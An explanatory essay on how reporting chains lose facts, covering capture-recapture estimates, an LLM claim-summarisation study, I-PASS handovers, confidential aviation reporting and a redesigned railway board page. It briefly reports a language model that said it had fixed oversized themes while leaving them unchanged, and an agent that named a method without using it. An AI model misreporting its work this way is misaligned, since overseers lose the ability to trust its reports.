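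Correcting the estimates is difficult. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, improved them with a factor based on experience. But *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) tried to adjust them using their errors on earlier inspections and found theoretical and empirical limits to that approach. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, a review by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, concluded that the field still lacked experience of using the method in practice. A board with two similar readers should therefore treat "five unseen" as a minimum.

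Even a minimum can be useful. *Apodex Discovery*, an AI research project, gave an agent the task of estimating how many different documents a source held. The agent named capture–recapture as its method but didn't use it, and claimed there were 100. The *Apodex Discovery* (2026) paper reports a corrected estimate based on 391 different documents, of which 336 had turned up once and 51 twice:

391 + 336²/(2 × 51) ≈ 1,498.

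When most documents turn up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all. The same formula works for issues listed by several readers.

### Listing every orphan

The most thorough test checks every item in the source and lists those missing from the summary. Morrissey (2026), in *ReadingMachine*, tried this with 152 documents on industrial policy. A language model extracted 17,752 short claims and sorted them into 34 themes. It then summarised each theme and compared the summary with the theme's claims, one batch at a time. Morrissey calls a claim an "orphan" if it belongs to a theme but is missing from that theme's summary. The software had the model add the orphans, revised the themes and began again.

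The number of orphans rose overall across five passes (14,008, 15,092, 15,318, 14,927 and 15,657). Morrissey gives several reasons why it did not fall with each pass.

- The instructions for finding orphans were deliberately strict, because a false alarm seemed less harmful than a missed omission.
- Each pass wrote the summaries afresh, so claims restored in one pass could disappear again in the next.
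- The summaries became more abstract under pressure of volume. The model might cover a claim about Chinese electric cars with a general sentence on technology, and the check would then count the claim as missing.

The model also had too little room for all the claims. An average theme had more than 500, and when a theme was too large for the model to read, the software showed it only a random sample.

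An orphan count therefore doesn't measure loss. The last count equals 88% of the claims, assuming each was counted once. If the check caught every real omission but also wrongly flagged half of the claims that were present, the true loss would be about 76%, by the formula for an imperfect checker. If it wrongly flagged four in five, the loss would be about 41%. Checking a random sample of orphans by hand could narrow this range, but Morrissey doesn't report doing so. The results come from one run, which took 14 hours and cost about $300. Only the charity that commissioned the research has reviewed them.

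Some omissions, such as missing citations, are easier to count because software can compare two lists of names, and no one has to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. At one stage, about a third of the citations had disappeared from the final text. After repairs, the text cited 137 of the 152 documents. A tester shouldn't rely on the writer's own account of the repairs, because when the model had to explain how it had fixed themes that were too large, it sometimes left them unchanged and reported that it had fixed them.

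Even a perfect check would find thousands of orphans in a good summary. Nearly every remark in the railway's 10,000 notes is rightly an orphan on the board page. A list of the orphans is more useful than a count, particularly if the checker groups similar items. Someone could then see three orphans about the same lathe together and ask whether they would change a decision.

### Events that left no record

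All these comparisons start from the raw record, so they can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. An independent observer can measure how much the record omits. In one study covered by the review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, medical records included only 31% of the smoking advice and 29% of the alcohol counselling heard on audio recordings of clinicians, but 83% of the blood-pressure measurements.

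For *How accurate is the medical record?* (2020), Weiner, Wang and colleagues sent actors with hidden recorders to see physicians. Over 105 visits, the physicians' notes left out 455 findings and included 181 that the recordings didn't support. A checker who had only the notes would have missed both kinds of error.

A railway could similarly send a second team to inspect some of the same wheelsets, or slip in a wheelset with a known crack. Either would show how often inspectors miss faults that the tester can detect. But the people doing the checking can miss things too. The people who watched physicians for a UCLA study were not physicians themselves and may have missed details, according to UCLA Health's *Half of content in physicians' notes may be inaccurate, study finds*. If neither team's gauges respond to a flaw in the steel, the second inspection will agree with the first, and the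 flaw will not appear in any sample, list or count.

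## How to build a chain that loses less

Once a test has shown where a chain loses facts, its designers can remove a layer, set a fixed format for its summaries, link those summaries to the original record, add a second route for information to reach the top, or require the layer to pass on doubts. Each remedy takes money or attention, and people can game most of them.

### Fewer layers or fewer subordinates

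An organisation can remove layers only by giving each manager more subordinates. The table compares two ways to manage 10,000 workers.

| Subordinates per manager | Levels of managers | Managers | Reports each manager condenses into one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 2,501 | 5 |
| 10 | 4 | 1,111 | 10 |

In the flatter organisation, managers rewrite each report four times instead of six, but each manager has to compress twice as much. If every layer in the taller organisation flips 10% of yes-or-no findings, the board gets 37% of them wrong. The flatter organisation does better as long as the extra reading doesn't push each manager's error rate above about 14%.

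Whether a chain loses less depends on how much attention its managers have to spare. Herbert Simon wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He concluded that a new office or computer relieves the rest of an organisation only if it takes in more information than it puts out. A manager who spends half an hour on each of ten reports needs five hours, which leaves little time to ring anyone with a question.

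A wider span also lets one person see more at once. If two of the railway's 50 depots have the same fault, the chance that both report to the same manager is 8% when each manager has five depots and 18% when each has ten.

Economists have also explained why tall hierarchies can be worth having despite their losses. In *The Firm as a Communication Network* (1994), Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont assume that reading a message takes time and that people get faster at handling one kind of information with practice. If specializing saves more time than communicating takes, a firm does better to divide the reading among specialists and send their results towards a centre. However, the model measures only time, so it leaves out the facts people drop.

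Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) treats a hierarchy as a way of passing up only the problems that people below can't solve. Suppose each fitter meets ten problems a day and solves nine. A specialist who needs 20 minutes for each remaining problem can serve 24 fitters in an eight-hour day. If training halves the unsolved problems, the specialist can serve 48, so training people at the bottom is another way to remove layers.

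A chain that reports only exceptions also needs a count of the problems people solved locally. If a fitter replaces three bad wheelsets and reports nothing, nobody further up learns that all three came off the same lathe.

### I-PASS, a fixed format for handovers

Without a set format, even experienced people omit whole categories. In *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* (Huber, Moyano and Blondon, 2024), 30 Geneva doctors handed over invented patients in their own way. On average, they passed on 52% of what three senior colleagues had listed as essential, and only 37% of what the doctors said was on that list. Supervisors did no better than junior doctors. In 54% of handovers, nobody mentioned what might go wrong overnight. Some of those omissions were correct, since the senior colleagues had listed no such warning for three of the eight cases.

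I-PASS, a programme for doctors changing shifts, gives that warning its own place. The name stands for the five parts of a handover:

- illness severity
- patient summary
- action list
- situation awareness and contingency plans, meaning what might go wrong and what to do then
- synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back.

When the receiver repeats a summary back, the sender can correct mistakes before they travel further. If a layer reverses 10% of findings and the repetition catches four in five of those errors, 2% remain. After four such layers, 7.5% of findings are wrong, compared with 30% without the repetition. The four-in-five rate is invented, but *Nursing handovers as resilient points of care* (Drach-Zahavy and Hadid, 2015) found fewer treatment errors after handovers in which the incoming team got a face-to-face spoken update and asked questions.

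The main evidence for I-PASS is *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014), a study of nine children's hospitals and departments in the United States and Canada. Doctors attended a two-hour workshop and an hour of role play, used a standard written form, and got feedback from senior staff who watched their handovers. The researchers compared six months before the change with the same six months a year later, covering 10,740 admissions.

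| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Diagnostic errors | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 |
| Preventable harm | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that was not preventable | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. Handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient in both periods. Medication errors made up about half of the original total, and the change in them was not statistically significant.

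### What before-and-after comparisons can't settle

The nine hospitals had no comparison group, so anything else that improved during the year could have contributed. The figures for unpreventable harm reduce this worry, because healthier patients or laxer record-keeping should have lowered them too. The doctors who classified the errors didn't know which period each came from, but the nurses who collected the reports did.

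The result also depends partly on the hospital that improved most. Without it, the fall in errors is 17%. At three of the nine hospitals, error rates didn't change significantly, though handovers improved there too.

*Handoff improvement and adverse event reduction programme implementation in paediatric intensive care units in Argentina* (Jorro-Barón, Suarez-Anzorena and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial that found no benefit. Six units adopted a Spanish version of the handoff format in random order, and units still waiting served as the comparison. Staff followed the format much more closely once it was introduced, but the rate of preventable harm was 60.4 per 1,000 patient-days with and without it. The 95% interval runs from 26% less harm to 34% more, so a useful benefit remains possible.

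Other studies mostly confirm that people adopt the format. In *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023), the share of written handovers that usually or always had all the key parts rose from 10% to 74% across 32 hospitals. Doctors reported 47% fewer cases of harm from bad handovers. But those doctors knew about the programme, only 59% answered the survey, and several of the researchers hold shares in a company that teaches I-PASS. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) found that surgical teams still followed the format after 18 months, but readmissions did not change significantly.

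The most impressive numbers come from the weakest comparisons. In *Impact of I-PASS handover training on compliance and communication quality* (Omer, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026), the share of handovers that mentioned pending tests and treatments rose from 15% to 100% at a Sudanese hospital. The figures come from 13 doctors who described their own practice before a senior consultant trained them and again about a week afterward.

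There is strong evidence that a format gets its items into the handover, but weaker evidence that patients benefit. A railway that adopts a format should check whether it then finds faults sooner, because clerks can fill every box with "none". The earlier experiments with printed sheets also suggest that less would be lost if each layer passed on the depot's own form and added to it instead of rewriting it.

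### Links back to the record

A provenance link is a pointer from a statement in a summary to the raw record it is based on. The director who reads "normal wear" can click on it and find that the inspector gave no cause. Links help with distortions but not with omissions, because a remark left out of the summary has no statement to link from.

The best target for a link is often a list. If "1%" links to the table of 50 depots, a director who opens it to check the total will also see the row with 20 defects, which she would miss if the link led to a document that only confirmed the total.

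Few people open links when they have no particular reason to. In *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (2020), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues found that about one page view in 300 led to a click on a reference. Directors have more at stake than Wikipedia readers but less time. Language models that could reopen their full history often failed to do so when they needed it.

It is safer to make checking somebody's job. Suppose a board page has 20 linked statements, one of them wrong, and an assistant checks the links for two of them at random each week. She has a 10% chance of finding the error in a given week, and a 65% chance over ten weeks if the error stays on the page. Writers who know about the checks also have a reason to be careful.

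Links work only while the records exist. The railway's inspectors write 520,000 notes a year. If each note has five photographs of 3 megabytes, a year's notes take up 7.8 terabytes. Storing them would cost about £160 a month at an assumed 2p per gigabyte, far less than the £200,000 cost of a single bad depot that nobody visits. Indexing the notes and protecting people named in them will probably cost more than storage. Inspectors may also write more guardedly if they think the board or a court will read their remarks. Limiting access to a few checkers would reduce that problem, but fewer people could then follow the links.

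An analyst can also use old notes to write each month's summary, working from all the month's notes instead of last month's summary. Liu's agents recovered much of what their chain had lost this way.

### Second routes upward

In *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), Anthony Downs discussed remedies for distortion, including bypassing levels of the hierarchy, getting overlapping reports from different offices, and correcting for the known bias of whoever wrote a report.

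A director who rings a depot herself bypasses the managers in between and can learn what they would rather keep from her. But staff may start taking every dispute to her, and a regional manager who first hears of a problem from the board loses authority over the depot. He may respond by telling his staff what to say when she rings. She can limit the damage by calling depots on a published rota, asking the same few open questions each time, and giving the manager her notes afterwards.

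Overlapping reports, in which two offices cover the same depots, let the director look for disagreements. The offices can defeat this check by agreeing on their figures first, which is also the easiest way for them to avoid awkward questions. Honest offices may also agree only because they relied on the same inspection or repeated the same error, so the director should ask each office where its figures came from.

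To correct for bias, the board has to know what the bias is. Downs sorted officials into types, according to Wikisum's *Downs*, a set of anonymous student notes. "Conservers" want security and convenience, while "zealots" push one narrow policy. A conserver might play down a fault that a zealot for new lathes would exaggerate, so the same correction can't work for both. Correcting can also make an accurate count wrong. If the board assumes that each of four offices cuts the defect count by 10%, it divides the count it receives by 0.9⁴. If all four offices were honest, the board will estimate 152 defects when there are only 100, which gives an honest manager a reason to start underreporting.

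Directors can also visit the workplace to learn things the form has no box for. Visits are a poor way to find a rare fault, because directors who visit one of 50 depots at random each week have only an 18% chance of reaching a given bad depot within ten weeks.

Visits by senior managers can do harm. In *The Effectiveness of Management-by-Walking-Around* (2015), Anita Tucker and Sara Singer randomly assigned hospitals to a programme in which senior managers observed staff at work and asked for ideas. On average, performance got worse. Results were better where senior managers took responsibility for fixing problems and where teams began with easy ones.

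### Confidential reporting in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. The incident was reported within United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's because there was no channel for passing it between the companies.

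The United States then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began work in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them, rather than to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA's analysts can call the person who filed a report to ask questions. They then remove identifying details, send out alerts about urgent hazards, and add the report to a public database. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional breach of the rules if the person reported it within ten days, but not if it involved a crime or an accident.

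This design takes managers who might be harmed by a report out of the chain and gives the person reporting something in return. It also lets any reader see the pilot's own account, which is the equivalent of the inspector's. Analysts know who wrote each report until they have finished with it, so they can check details that would stay uncertain in an anonymous note.

The waiver affects which problems pilots report. It gives a pilot who has flown at the wrong height a strong reason to report it, while a pilot who notices a confusing chart would report it only out of goodwill. Reporting is also voluntary, so nobody should use the number of reports as an accident rate or as a target for managers.

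Confidentiality is harder to keep on a smaller scale. If only one inspector at a depot works beside a certain lathe, removing her name from a report about it won't hide who wrote it. Britain's railways have had a confidential service of this kind, CIRAS, since the 1990s. A service that covers many companies can at least wait for similar reports and combine them, which makes each author harder to identify. That delay is acceptable if the reports are about a badly designed form, but not if they are about a cracked wheel. Managers may also resent learning about their own depot from outsiders, so the service should let them answer a report but not stop it.

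### Carrying doubt to the top

In reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and a separate scale from "very low" to "very high" expresses confidence in a finding. But readers don't always apply these definitions. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu et al., 2009) describes experiments in which people took the IPCC's probability words to mean values closer to 50% than the definitions allowed. Printing the numbers beside the words reduced the error.

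The IPCC's summaries for policymakers are another example of rewriting a carefully qualified text. Scientists draft each summary and revise it after written comments from governments. Government delegates then meet the scientists and approve it sentence by sentence, and every sentence has to be consistent with the full report. Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, compared drafts of eight summaries with the final versions and found that all eight had grown, by 17 to 53%.

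Mach and colleagues classified 886 revisions to one summary, on the impacts of climate change, by purpose, allowing up to two purposes each. Changing the degree of qualification made up 5% of the purposes, so it was a purpose of about one revision in ten. Its share was similar when the scientists revised alone (5%) and when governments were in the room (6%). The study doesn't report whether these changes strengthened or weakened the qualifications. Mach and colleagues also relied on their own close knowledge of the drafting to judge the purposes, which makes their classification difficult to check independently.

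Political disagreement had two opposite effects on the length of a passage.

| Passage | Words in the draft | Words in the final version |
|---|---|---|
| Decadal variability and the "hiatus" in warming | 54 | 128 |
| Cumulative emissions | 145 | 275 |
| International cooperation on emissions | 677 | 233 |
| Box on the aim of the UN climate treaty, in one summary | 156 | 0 |

Delegates usually added explanation where they could agree, but they cut text where they couldn't. A reader of the final version would see the added explanation but not the box that was cut. Requiring everyone's consent therefore protects against careless omissions, but it also lets any participant block a statement.

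According to *Changing climate change*, the passage on cumulative emissions survived strong opposition from China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil, and was reportedly the last part of that summary to win approval. The scientists had heard about the objections in advance and had prepared support for each sentence of the underlying chapter. A link to the record can thus help writers defend a statement and help readers check it.

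Even then, the message may not reach readers. The 2025 study *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* found that members of the British parliament underestimated how soon emissions had to peak, despite the IPCC's summaries.

A dissent note preserves a disagreement that a single confidence level would hide, but the next rewrite can weaken it. The classified American estimate of Iraq's weapons in October 2002 named the agencies that disputed that certain aluminium tubes were for making nuclear fuel, including the Energy Department, which had the government's main experts on the equipment. The public version, published the same month, mentioned only that "some" specialists disagreed, so readers could not tell that the doubters included the people best placed to judge.

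A chain can preserve doubts by putting them in a separate field that later layers copy word for word. Over four layers, 92% of hedges survive if each layer keeps 98% of them, compared with 6% if each layer has an even chance of dropping a hedge. The field should hold a probability, the evidence for it, and the name of anyone who disagrees. Where a language model writes the summary, its instructions should include an explicit request for dangers and doubts, since that helped in the pilot with status reports.

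People can misuse this field too. An engineer who attaches a dissent to every decision can always say he gave a warning. Others will put every probability at 50%. The railway can discourage both by keeping the forecasts and checking them later. If an engineer gives 20 lathes a 40% chance each of a fault, about eight should be faulty.

### A new page for the railway's board

The railway's old board page read "defect rate 1%, on target". A new page for the same week could look like the one below, which adds invented details to the original example.

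| Line | This week |
|---|---|
| Total | 100 defects in 10,000 wheelsets (1%, on target) |
| Worst depot | Depot 17, with 20 defects in 200 wheelsets (10%) |
| Spread | The other 49 depots had 0 to 3 defects each. The standard deviation is 2.7, and chance alone would give about 1.4 |
| Exceptions (2 of 2 shown) | Depot 17 is above 5%. An inspector there traced three defects this month to one lathe |
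| Doubt | The regional engineer puts the chance of a faulty lathe at 40%, based on its vibration record. The depot manager disagrees |
| Left out | Cracks under 5 mm, the causes of most defects, and 212 remarks that nobody above the depots has read |
| Source | Links to the table of 50 depots and to the notes behind each exception |

The author of the board page can't write these lines from the old dashboard, which has only a rate for each region. Each region also has to send its number of depots n, its total defects Σx, the sum of the squares of its depots' counts Σx², and its highest count with the depot's name. Head office adds up the first three and picks the highest of the fourth. For the whole railway,

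variance = Σx²/n − (Σx/n)² = 574/50 − 2² = 7.48,

and its square root is the standard deviation, 2.7. These figures come out exactly the same however many layers do the adding, whereas an average of the regions' standard deviations would generally be wrong.

Naming the worst depot brings the directors' average weekly cost down from £20,000 to £1,000 in the earlier example, provided they send a team only when that depot's defect count reaches a set threshold. Some depot is always the worst, and if 100 defects fall by chance among 50 identical depots, it will usually have five or six. Sending a team there every week would cost £10,000 a week, nearly all of it spent on sound depots. With a threshold of ten defects, or 5%, chance alone would trigger a visit only about once in eight years.

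The exceptions line needs a fixed rule, so that no manager can leave his own depot off it. Here the rule could be to list any depot above 5%, any cause that an inspector names three times in a month, and any depot that sent no figures. The line also needs a limit, perhaps five items, or it will grow until nobody reads it. The directors can see from the count "2 of 2 shown" whether the limit has cut anything.

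The "Left out" line gives examples because a general warning that the page is incomplete wouldn't bring any particular omission to mind. It includes the number of unread remarks, 212, so that the directors can act on it, for instance by having someone read 59 of them. The line can list only omissions its writer knows about, so someone from outside the chain should review it after each test.

The page takes perhaps two minutes to read, which is short enough for a board. The greater risk is that depot managers will soon learn that reporting ten defects puts their depot on the page. Those with eleven or twelve may start recording small cracks as "wear" to stay below ten, so the railway should send its second inspection teams most often to depots that report eight or nine.
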